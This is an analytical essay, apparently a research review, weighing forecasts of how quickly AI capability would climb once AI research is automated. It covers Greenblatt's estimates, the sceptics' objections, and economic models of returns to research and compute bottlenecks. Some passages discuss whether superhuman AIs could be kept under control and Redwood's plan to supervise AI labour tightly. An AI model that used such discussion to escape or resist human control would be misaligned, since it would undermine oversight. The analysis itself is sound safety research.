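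His 2025 estimate that progress would run 20 times faster was for the beginning of the process, when the easiest improvements would still be available. If that pace lasted a whole year, it would produce 20 years' worth of progress, compared with four or five in the 2026 estimate. But his 2025 estimate for the full year implies that the AIs would slow down. If algorithms normally improve fourfold a year, six orders of magnitude would take ten years at the normal rate, so getting there in one year means averaging about ten times that rate.

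In the conversion post of June 2025, he also equated six orders of magnitude with about five years of overall progress, because effective compute was growing about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 50,000 in four years and about 760,000 in five. The four or five years he gave in August 2026 therefore correspond to roughly five to six orders of magnitude, the same as in February 2025. The eight years of algorithmic progress in his comparison of GPT-3 and Mythos also fit reasonably well with an average of ten times the normal rate.

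So the two sets of figures agree, and the apparent conflict comes from comparing a starting speed with a total. Greenblatt produced both sets using much the same reasoning, so their agreement shows that his estimates are consistent but doesn't independently confirm them.

His view of the speed has also stayed about the same, though he now expects full automation sooner. In 2025 he had argued that an earlier date should go with a faster year afterwards, because if AIs climb quickly from the level of an average employee to that of the best researcher, they will already be improving fast when full automation arrives. But he warned against counting the same acceleration twice. His "year of progress" means a year at the pace people would set without AI help, and AIs are already helping. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that they make AI research labour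 about 1.7 times as productive. As this figure grows, recent years become a worse guide to the pace without AI help.

### How far above the experts a year would lead

In the June 2025 Redwood Research post *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt tried to estimate how much ability AIs gain from more effective compute. He called the post more speculative and confusing than his usual work. A company can use better software to run more copies of an AI, run them faster or make them smarter. Greenblatt guessed that one sensible mix for each tenfold rise in effective compute would be three times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast, with skill about 1.2 standard deviations higher.

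A standard deviation here measures how much people in one profession differ in ability. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone four above ranks about 63rd. Someone five above would be slightly better than the best person in the profession.

Applying the tenfold step six times gives Greenblatt's picture of the year:

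| | At full automation | After six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running in parallel | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill compared with the best humans | slightly below | about 6 standard deviations above |

The last row means taking the best person in a field and adding an improvement larger than the difference between that person and an average colleague. Greenblatt thought the human range probably ends at seven to nine standard deviations above the median, and these AIs would be at about eleven. He had first tried a simpler measure based on rank, in which each tenfold rise is like moving from 200th place to 10th, but found it too conservative above the human range. He thought the best Go program anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a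 billion Earths, by a much larger margin than a measure based on rank predicts.

His estimate of about one standard deviation per tenfold rise comes mainly from exam results. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test, 1.2 higher on the law school test and 1.9 higher on advanced calculus. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models also each improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics, with roughly ten times as much effective compute at each step.

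Greenblatt got larger numbers from other comparisons. Human brain volume varies by about 12% per standard deviation, and each standard deviation of volume is associated with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 steps of 12%, which would correspond to six standard deviations of IQ. Greenblatt gave this estimate less weight than past progress in machine learning, because he expected automated research to continue that progress in the same way, at least at first. He also thought six might be too high, since the same genes or the effects of ageing might influence both brain size and IQ. The training record of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, suggested two to four standard deviations.

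All of this evidence comes from tests with clear answers, and most of it from abilities within the human range, whereas the forecast is about research ability far above that range. Greenblatt noted that the best researchers at an AI company seem to get much more out of its computing power than typical ones do, which suggests that extra skill still helps near the top of the human range. But he also thought it plausible that the benefits drop sharply just beyond the best humans, in which case the AIs would be six standard deviations better by extrapolation but not much more useful.

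He checked the result using the pace of progress through the human range. He put the gap between a typical employee at an AI company and its best few researchers at about three standard deviations. If AIs take two years to cross that gap, five years of progress would add 7.5 standard deviations, close to the 7.2 from the first method. This agreement depends on the assumed two years. In another of his examples, AIs cross the gap in one calendar year, but progress is already running at three times the normal rate, so the gap represents three years of normal progress. Five more years of normal progress would then add about five standard deviations.

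Even the lower result would put the AIs far ahead of the best humans, with a huge number of copies. If Greenblatt's central estimate is right, the AIs at the end of the year would be wildly superhuman. He wrote that they would "certainly vastly outcompete the whole world" at mental work and that people probably could not control them with fairly ordinary methods. He and MIRI therefore mostly agree on where the climb leads.

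### Abundant AI labour comes first

The first column of Greenblatt's table is as important to Redwood as the second. At full automation, a company would already have the equivalent of a million excellent researchers, none of them wildly superhuman. In one month they could do more than 80,000 years of human research labour, although they would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

AIs would also do a lot of research before that moment. Greenblatt said in August 2026 that they could already match mediocre machine learning researchers, though he did not consider this very useful to a company. If full automation comes around 2031, companies will have had about five years with AIs that are between mediocre and excellent at research. Redwood therefore expects large amounts of AI labour to have been available for some time before wildly superhuman AI arrives.

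The year of rapid progress would probably also have intermediate stages. To improve through several generations in twelve months, a company would have to shorten its training runs, and Greenblatt expected this to favour smaller and faster models. He also expected the company to keep many copies of weaker models for work that doesn't need the best one. If so, the developers of each new system would have many copies of a slightly weaker one available.

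According to a summary by Raemon, who is sceptical of this plan, its supporters hope to run many of these AIs under tight control, starting with fairly simple experimental work. Once they trusted the AIs more, they would give them more open-ended research, so that a short slowdown could contain far more months' worth of alignment research than it otherwise would. The plan requires this labour to be available in time, though what it could achieve is a separate dispute.

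The AIs might not stay at the most useful level for long, however. At Greenblatt's starting pace of 20 times the normal rate, effective compute would rise about tenfold every month. AIs that began one standard deviation below the best humans in most research fields would be two above the best humans in two or three months. If the progress were spread evenly over the year, the same improvement would take about five months.

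This AI labour might also be extremely abundant inside one or two companies but scarce everywhere else, including among independent safety researchers and governments. Greenblatt expected the price of computing power to rise steeply as companies found more valuable uses for it, and thought the automation of some other jobs could stall or even reverse.

All these estimates assume the company goes as fast as it can. Greenblatt thought a company might just barely keep control of AIs about four standard deviations above the human range if it strictly limited their speed and numbers and had people check much of their work. The company would then lose much of the progress the AIs could otherwise make. Redwood's case for a usable period therefore depends mainly on the years before full automation, and on whether a company would be willing to slow down once it got there.

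## The case that the climb would stall

Redwood's forecast requires AIs to take over AI research and then keep improving well past the best people. Few sceptics deny that AI can help to build AI. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, for example, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. Patel raised two possibilities with Greenblatt. Automated research might soon stop producing much better systems, or it might continue but produce an AI that is brilliant at machine learning and a few similar subjects and much worse than people at many other things.

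### Ideas that are hard to check

AIs learn fastest from tasks that a computer can grade. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested, using mathematics as his example, that this might take them only so far. AIs have found counterexamples to specific conjectures, but none has come up with anything like topology or group theory. He suspected that machine learning also needs some of this more creative work. Scaling laws are easy to explain now, but someone first had to decide to study how a model's size and its training data should grow together, choose the experiments and find a revealing way to plot the results. The benefit came later, in better large models. An AI that trains by making a small network learn faster gets little practice at choosing what to study and how.

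Greenblatt thought the difference was one of degree. AIs already find constructions and connections that add a little understanding, which he called the equivalent of "baby's first new theory". Founding group theory was one of the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics, so AIs may simply not be good enough yet to match it. He also expected machine learning to need fewer deep ideas than mathematics does.

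Patel then asked why progress had been so slow if clever researchers can make breakthroughs with little computing power. Many people were trying to get models to reason in 2022, but the methods didn't work until far more computing power was available. Greenblatt blamed bugs and badly chosen settings. His explanation is plausible, but events would have looked much the same if computing power had been the real obstacle.

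Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a broader version of Patel's objection in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He said that "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successor, could refer to two very different things. An AI might suggest many small changes to a model's design, test them automatically and keep whatever works, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search". Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI. He thought self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, since a computer can measure both, but he saw no comparable way to measure creativity.

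He suggested that people are creative partly because they build ideas from a few very simple pieces. They also change how they picture a problem as they work on it, so they can sleep on it and solve it better the next day. He thought today's AI systems cannot do this. He described these explanations as hypotheses that still need testing.

Narayanan's view that efficiency could improve greatly supports much of Greenblatt's argument, because more efficient training raises effective compute without new chips. Until now, increases in effective compute have made models more capable at almost everything, including work that is hard to grade. Narayanan's expectation of a stall depends on this pattern weakening, and he gives reasons to suspect that it will but no measurements.

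If research judgement is very hard to learn from graded exercises, the most direct effect is to delay the full automation of AI research. A moderately superhuman AI, by definition, already has better judgement than the top experts. The climb would stall after that only if AIs could learn judgement up to about the level of the best people and then got stuck, which could happen if they were learning it from people.

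### Learning from experts

Patel thinks they largely are. Companies pay lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write out how they solve problems and to help build *training environments*, the simulated tasks on which AIs practise. He said this had become an industry worth tens of billions of dollars, and argued that improving GPT-3.5's coding in 2022 would have been very difficult without human experts. He also cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, a company in this business.

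Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on computing power as on data. Patel pointed out that oil makes up only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that a small share of spending can be essential, but Greenblatt was talking about a partial cut. He thought that removing the last two doublings of expert data, leaving about a quarter of it, would not make a huge difference. He attributed most of the recent improvement in training environments to a better understanding of which ones to build, and to AIs doing much of the building.

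Greenblatt proposed a comparison to test this. Mythos would train a new model using today's methods, material from the internet and very little expert data. It would train another using the methods of 2024 and an enormous amount of expert data. He expected the first approach to do quite well, though he said it was unclear which model to start from.

Patel is running a related experiment with a college student, Jerry Han. They are training models on 2026 data using the best methods from each year since 2019, and then using current methods on the data from each of those years. Greenblatt warned that the word "data" could mislead here, because the text used in the first stage of training has improved mainly because developers have learned how to filter it, and AIs could do that research themselves. So even if newer data explained most of the progress, this would support Patel only if the data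 had improved because people supplied more knowledge.

According to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel's underlying view is that an AI learns to do something only from checkable examples of it, although it can combine what it has learned. The commentary then asks what examples developers had of AIs doing what current AIs do. If the answer is that the AIs learned from simpler examples and put the pieces together, Patel needs to explain why the same process could not go further. This is a good objection to a strict version of his view, but a milder version, in which AIs need some examples fairly close to the task, is harder to refute.

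Expert data could matter more above human level than below it, because nobody can write out how a wildly superhuman lawyer would argue a case, and people would have trouble grading the result. If AIs could learn only from tasks that people had written and could mark, they might master all of them and stop a little above the best humans. Human engineers respond by writing harder tasks, and an AI as good as those engineers could do the same wherever there is a reliable way to mark the answers. Much of AI research has a reliable test, which is whether a new training method produces a better network for the same computing power, and it works however clever the inventor is. Diplomacy has no such test, so a shortage of expert data is more likely to hold an AI back there than to stop it improving at AI research.

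### Politics and chip factories

Patel was most sceptical that skill at one kind of work would spread to others. Developers can put a coding problem in a sealed computer environment and run it thousands of times, but they can't do the same with running a business for several years or negotiating a trade deal. He imagined a future GPT-8 designing GPT-9. GPT-8 could check whether GPT-9 was better at machine learning, but might have no way to tell whether it was better at politics. Even OpenAI's staff had to use GPT-4.5 before deciding that it was disappointing.

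Greenblatt thought developers could leave chip factories out of the training data and instead train an AI in a great many unfamiliar situations where it has to learn quickly, manage limited resources and recover from its mistakes. An AI that became very good at this could learn to be an engineer on the job at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer.

He gave the example of an AI changing a large, unfamiliar program. He estimated that today's best models can learn as much about the code in an hour as a person would in a few weeks, but that their understanding then levels off well short of that of someone who has worked on the program for two years. Anthropic's models from around the beginning of 2025 could match perhaps a day of human study. These are rough impressions from a field in which companies train their AIs especially hard, but they suggest that AIs are getting better at learning on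 the job. They also show that AIs still lack the kind of deep familiarity that Patel thinks a politician or factory engineer needs.

Patel said that a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that someone with a talent for learning new fields would do pretty well, given time to practise and talk to people. He thinks most fields, though not all, are fairly shallow. Neither had direct evidence about diplomacy, and Patel said that how well skills transfer was an empirical question.

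Greenblatt next argued that AIs might not need political skill. If they were extremely good at designing chips, robots and factories as well as AI, they could transform the world anyway. Patel compared them to visitors to the eighteenth century who can't follow events in Parliament but know how to build steamships and Maxim guns. Greenblatt added that people might not understand the research the AIs were doing or the economy they were building, which would be dangerous in itself.

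This argument answers the objection about politics well. An AI that far surpassed every human institution at research would be overwhelmingly powerful even if it gave poor speeches. The argument works less well for chip manufacture, a skill on Greenblatt's own list. If what AIs learn in software does not carry over to factories, they can't begin the rapid industrial expansion he describes. They could keep improving their own software, but only with roughly the chips people had already made.

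### Learning from real use

Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra published in April 2025, he argued that AIs can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so while doing real work in real organisations. That experience takes time to accumulate, and few people want to be test subjects while a system is still making expensive mistakes. He thought this partly explained why AI tools that write research reports had become useful sooner than those that do people's shopping.

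Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether practice in games and simulations could replace most of this experience. After ten million attempts at various video games, an AI might need only ten thousand examples of real legal work instead of ten million. She thought AIs were unreliable mainly because they were still poor at noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If they reached human level at both, they might become reliable in many jobs at once. Narayanan thought a slower process was more likely but agreed that her scenario was possible.

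He also gave examples of what would change his mind. One was an AI that learned a practical skill, such as planning a wedding or driving a car, almost entirely in a laboratory. Another was a general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it.

In July 2026 Narayanan still held that AI's reliability lagged behind its ability. He reported that, in his team's tests of models released over roughly two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. By reliability he meant, among other things, whether an AI succeeds at the same task every time and whether it can tell when it has failed. He expected businesses and professions to take decades to reorganise around AI, much as factory owners took forty years to work out how to arrange their factories around electric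 power.

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that court cases, regulations and old computer systems slow the spread of AI through the economy but have less effect on how fast models improve. An AI company is also a real organisation, where AIs can learn from doing research every day without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt them. So Narayanan's speed limit is weakest in AI research, the field that matters most for the climb. Cotra feared that companies would use AI mainly to speed up AI and hardware research, and that the rest of the world would see little of the effect until very late. Narayanan found this unlikely because he thinks much of the necessary learning has to come from wider use. But he said his views would change substantially if AI companies began giving their AIs broad authority over things like purchasing and leading teams.

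In his keynote, he allowed for the same possibility, saying that his account of slow economic change holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He argues separately that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, partly because there are limits that no amount of intelligence removes. Clinical trials can take ten to fifteen years, and chaos theory rules out precise weather forecasts a year ahead. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like weather forecasting, and that people are already close to the best possible performance at them. Some such tasks surely exist, but an AI that couldn't predict next year's weather could still be far better than people at designing weapons or other AIs.

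Narayanan also argued that human performance depends much more on learning and tools than on biology. AI is one of those tools, so people who use it should improve along with it, and he thinks they can stay ahead of AIs working alone. Chess is a counterexample. In *Full Transcript*, a 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky pointed out that a person who overrules a top chess program will make a worse move unless they consult an even stronger one. People can keep up by using AI only as long as they can improve on what it does alone.

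### If one kind of AI reaches its limit

The climb could also stall if *large language models* (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can't be improved much further. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta that just making them larger would never produce human-level AI, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The article reports little hard evidence that the gains from scaling are about to end, but describes researchers who are putting billions into alternatives in case they do.

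MIRI's side replies that if LLMs top out, another kind of AI will probably get past their limit. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, part of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that the answer is unclear and that the book's warning was not about LLMs in particular. Researchers have already found a way round one supposed limit, that LLMs could not carry out long chains of reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* expects that if scaling stopped working, the leading companies would spend "a few months of confusion" trying out ideas they already had, and progress would then resume.

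This reply makes a convincing case that wildly superhuman AI will eventually arrive, but it concedes a good deal about timing. Another page of the book's resources, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, allows that the next important advance might need "an entirely different architecture and a decade of scientific advancements", and notes that the design behind modern chatbots dates from 2017 and took until 2022 to mature. In its view, such a delay would not change the outcome. But a decade with AIs slightly better than the best experts would make the climb slow and give people far more time with those AIs than Redwood expects. In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky hoped for a ten-year pause of this kind, though he did not predict one.

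A stall might not last ten years. If the AIs that had reached their limit were already better than top human researchers, a company could set huge numbers of them to work looking for a new design. Without such help, people took about five years to turn the 2017 design into ChatGPT. A stall could still last a long time if the new design depended on something that extra researchers can't supply quickly, such as many more chips or years of experience in the physical world.

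## Whether AI research can outrun diminishing returns and limited compute

Even if AI research were fully automated, diminishing returns or a shortage of chips for experiments might prevent a jump in capability. Economists have long studied both problems in other industries. Several now use the same methods to study whether AIs could keep improving AI software faster and faster with a nearly fixed stock of chips. They call this a *software intelligence explosion*.

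### How the doubling times add up

Software efficiency, *S*, measures how much a company can do with a given amount of computing power. When *S* doubles, the company can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI on the same chips. Let *I* be all the research effort that has ever gone into the software. A standard model of innovation, which descends from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, assumes (leaving out constants) that

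*S* = *I*^*r*

The exponent *r*, the *returns to research effort*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Doubling that total doubles efficiency if *r* = 1, quadruples it if *r* = 2, and raises it by about 40% if *r* = 0.5.

For *S* to double, *I* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), which is about 2.7 at *r* = 0.7, 1.8 at *r* = 1.2 and 1.4 at *r* = 1.9. The next doubling needs the same proportional growth from a higher base, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. This factor is always above 1, so ideas get harder to find in this model even when progress is speeding up.

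After full automation, AIs do the research, and their number rises in proportion to *S*. Research effort therefore arrives at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *cS*, where *c* is a constant. After each doubling there is 2^(1/*r*) times as much research to do and twice as large a workforce to do it, so the next doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. At *r* = 1 the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. This is the balance that Yudkowsky described with his *k*, in a form that researchers can try to estimate from data.

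Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take 4.5 months as the present doubling time for software efficiency. If full automation began at that pace, the model would give these results:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Time for a millionfold gain (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
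| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 20 years | about 400 years |
| 1.0 | equally long | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 15 months | 16 months |

A millionfold gain, the top of the range Greenblatt gave in 2025 for the first year, is about twenty doublings. The effect of a small difference in *r* grows from slight over the first few doublings to enormous over twenty.

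At *r* = 1.9 the second thousandfold gain takes less than a month. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 3.2, 2.3, 1.7 and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into about 16 months, at which point software in the model becomes infinitely efficient. At *r* = 1.2 this happens after about 41 months. This is impossible in reality, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and chips can run only so fast. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remark that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a researcher known for his work on the early GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

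At some point, then, *r* must fall below 1. The model may describe the early part of an acceleration fairly well, but it does not predict where that part ends.

### Estimates of *r*

Chan and 21 colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, published a paper in September 2026. They conclude that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed, but suggests that a software intelligence explosion is possible. On diminishing returns they rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill, who studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it for success). Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

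Estimating *r* in a field requires knowing how much research went into it and how much its software improved. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research, and took the rate of improvement from earlier studies. Those studies give only an average rate for each field, not yearly figures, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was steady. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with assumed starting probabilities, to find the values of *r* that fit.

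The results are very uncertain, though the 90% interval for language models, about 1.07 to 3.2, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7, so those fields might have been above or below the threshold.

Counting papers also misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. If research in neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the research in the count, the true *r* is higher than the estimate, and if it grew faster, it is lower.

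A more serious problem is that computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period, so some of the improvement that these studies attribute to better software may have been possible only because companies had more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias the estimates upward, and that *r* would be lower if the number of chips stayed nearly fixed. They also say *r* could be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and because a smarter AI may be worth more to research than any number of mediocre ones.

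Estimates of *r* are lower when researchers count chips as a research input along with people. Ho and Whitfill's second estimate uses figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold, which makes *r* about 0.96. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that both input and efficiency tripled each year, which makes *r* exactly 1. These estimates apply when people and chips increase together, and returns should be lower if only the number of researchers increases.

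### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates across the three fields. In their calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and software progress becomes ten times faster about 17 months after full automation. At that speed, they write, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

I have some reservations about this number. The calculation uses a slightly more general formula than the one above, with the rate of discovery proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ. It sets λ at 1.40, the average of the estimates. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast, but I would expect the speed to less than double, since researchers duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, and hope that *r* is still about right.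 With λ at 1 and the same average *r* of about 1.4, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months.

The same formula reaches infinite efficiency about two months after it reaches the tenfold pace, so the result lies close to the point where the model must break down. The result is also very sensitive to *r*. With λ at 1, it ranges from 11 months to nearly eight years across the interval of *r* for language models.

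The "five weeks" figure applies only to software progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If software improved ten times as fast as usual but the stock of chips stayed fixed, a normal year of overall progress would therefore take about ten weeks.

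However, Chan and colleagues start their calculation at today's pace and leave out any sudden gain from adding a workforce of AI researchers, such as Greenblatt's twentyfold speed-up at full automation. That gain could be very large. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. If all of that capacity went to research, it would match 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

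Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They find that it would be if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, raised research effort by 15%. A rough calculation from Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gives about 9%. The researchers think those reports are probably too generous, but they also expect the figure to be rising, so it is a poor guide to what would happen after full automation.

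### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A taxi company with ten cars gains little by hiring a thousand drivers. AI research would be like this if every useful idea needed a large experiment and the chips for experiments were already busy. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. If σ is above 1, output can grow without limit as one input increases, even if the other is fixed. If σ is below 1, the fixed input eventually caps output.

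*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If companies respond by buying far more computing power per employee, that suggests they can use it in place of people.

Treated this way, the data give a σ of 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of computing power relative to salaries went with a 2.6% rise in computing power per employee. If this estimate is right, research labour and computing power would be good substitutes, and a software intelligence explosion would need only an *r* above 1.

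But the size of a useful experiment may grow with the size of the best models. A method that works in a small network can fail in a much larger one, so researchers may need to test it at close to full scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore did a second version of their analysis, in which they measured research computing power by the number of near-full-scale experiments it could run. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make AI research much like the taxi company.

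The two versions disagree because one counts calculations, which became cheaper, and the other counts full-scale experiments, which became more expensive. The price of an experiment rose even relative to salaries because the largest training runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper, but companies kept paying for them. If we count calculations, companies appear to have switched to an input that had become cheap, but if we count experiments, they appear to have paid more and more for something that staff could not replace.

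Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. They have better data for the version that counts calculations. But if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed its estimate of σ, and the estimate changed drastically.

Both estimates are weak evidence. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the higher estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89. They also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody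 has shown that it did.

### Between no limit and a complete block

Automation could still speed up software progress substantially if σ is below 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought works through a case in which σ is about 0.83 and unlimited superintelligent labour makes software progress about 30 times faster. If labour and experiments have equal weight at the start, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 32 in Davidson's case, 512 at σ = 0.9 and 2 at σ = 0.5.

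Such a burst might be short, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort stayed at its ceiling. With *r* at 1, the pace of progress would halve every time efficiency doubled, so a thirtyfold speed-up would disappear after five doublings, or about half a year. The company's software would then be about 30 times as efficient, a gain that would take a little over a year of ordinary AI progress, and the company would be back at its old pace.

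Ho and Whitfill consider the case in which σ is exactly 1, where the benefit of extra labour depends on labour's share of research spending. They put computing power's share at about two-thirds, based partly on OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. If labour accounts for the other third, doubling it makes research only 26% faster. The effective value of *r* falls to a third of the original estimate, so 1.2 becomes 0.4 and 1.9 becomes 0.63. All of their estimates are then below 1, which means progress slows after each doubling. This seriously weakens the argument that the range of 1.2 to 1.9 is evidence for an explosion.

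The objection assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If doubling *S* let a company run twice as many useful experiments as well as twice as many researchers, both inputs would grow together, so it wouldn't matter how well one could replace the other.

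Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that this fails if the useful experiments are near full scale. A company that improves its algorithms will normally use them in its largest training run too, so that run still uses the same number of chips, and the company can run no more experiments of that size than before. AIs could get round this by learning to predict large-scale results from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale were good enough, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment. But a single improvement of this kind would raise the limit on progress without removing it. To keep accelerating, the AIs would have to predict large-scale results from smaller and smaller tests.

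Researchers already use scaling laws to predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones, so it is not far-fetched that an AI could learn about large models from small experiments. But in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports from his team's work at the University of Chicago that the individual improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test.

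Some discoveries may be of little use without more chips. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power used in training. Better algorithms help only while *A* is below *T*. After that, a company's models would not improve until it got more chips, however good its discoveries were. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that AI works this way, but past progress would look much the same under this formula as under the usual one, because *A* and *T* grew together.

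Computing capacity would also grow as AI improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company that tripled its chips in the year after full automation could run more experiments, but not nearly enough to match a workforce that had grown a thousandfold.

### Training runs and the last human tasks

The largest training runs can take three months or more. At *r* = 1.9, the third doubling in the model takes 2.3 months and the eighth about two weeks, so the AIs would discover improvements faster than a company could train new models that use them. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress.

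Companies could avoid some of the delay from long training runs. Improvements that let an existing model run on less compute take effect almost immediately, and developers can improve a model repeatedly after its main training. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would also let a company produce an equally capable model in nine days instead of three months, though it couldn't use the same gain to make the model more capable. Long training runs are therefore more likely to split a fast rise in capability into a few large steps than to prevent it, and each step could last several weeks.

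Tasks that AIs cannot do also limit how much research can speed up. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and do it no faster than before, research can become at most ten times faster, however quickly AIs do the rest. If the human share falls to a hundredth, the maximum rises to a hundred times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a formal model of this limit, in which better technology both provides more AI labour and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

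Progress can also be uneven within AI research. Suppose two processes each take half of the computing power needed to run a model, and AIs learn to improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the computing power it uses to zero, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that looks self-sustaining until the part that AIs can't improve takes up most of the computing power. They expect AIs to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less in designing new kinds of model.

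Chan and colleagues report a more optimistic theoretical result by Davidson and three economists. If AIs automate both software and hardware research quickly enough, growth can become explosive even though some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody has good data on which tasks those would be. By definition none of them remain after full automation, so they mainly affect how long full automation takes. If the last few human tasks took a long time to automate, people would have more time with very capable AIs before the climb to overwhelmingly superhuman AI began, as Redwood hopes.

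### How large an explosion could get

Davidson guesses that software could improve by about ten orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. He puts *r* at about 1.7 and assumes that it falls steadily to zero as software approaches those limits, dropping by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of improvement.

On these assumptions, *r* falls to 1 when software is about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as efficient as at the start. Progress accelerates until then and slows afterwards. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the model above predicts that the pace of progress will peak after a year and a half, at about ten times the starting pace. Over the fastest twelve months, software efficiency improves by about five orders of magnitude.

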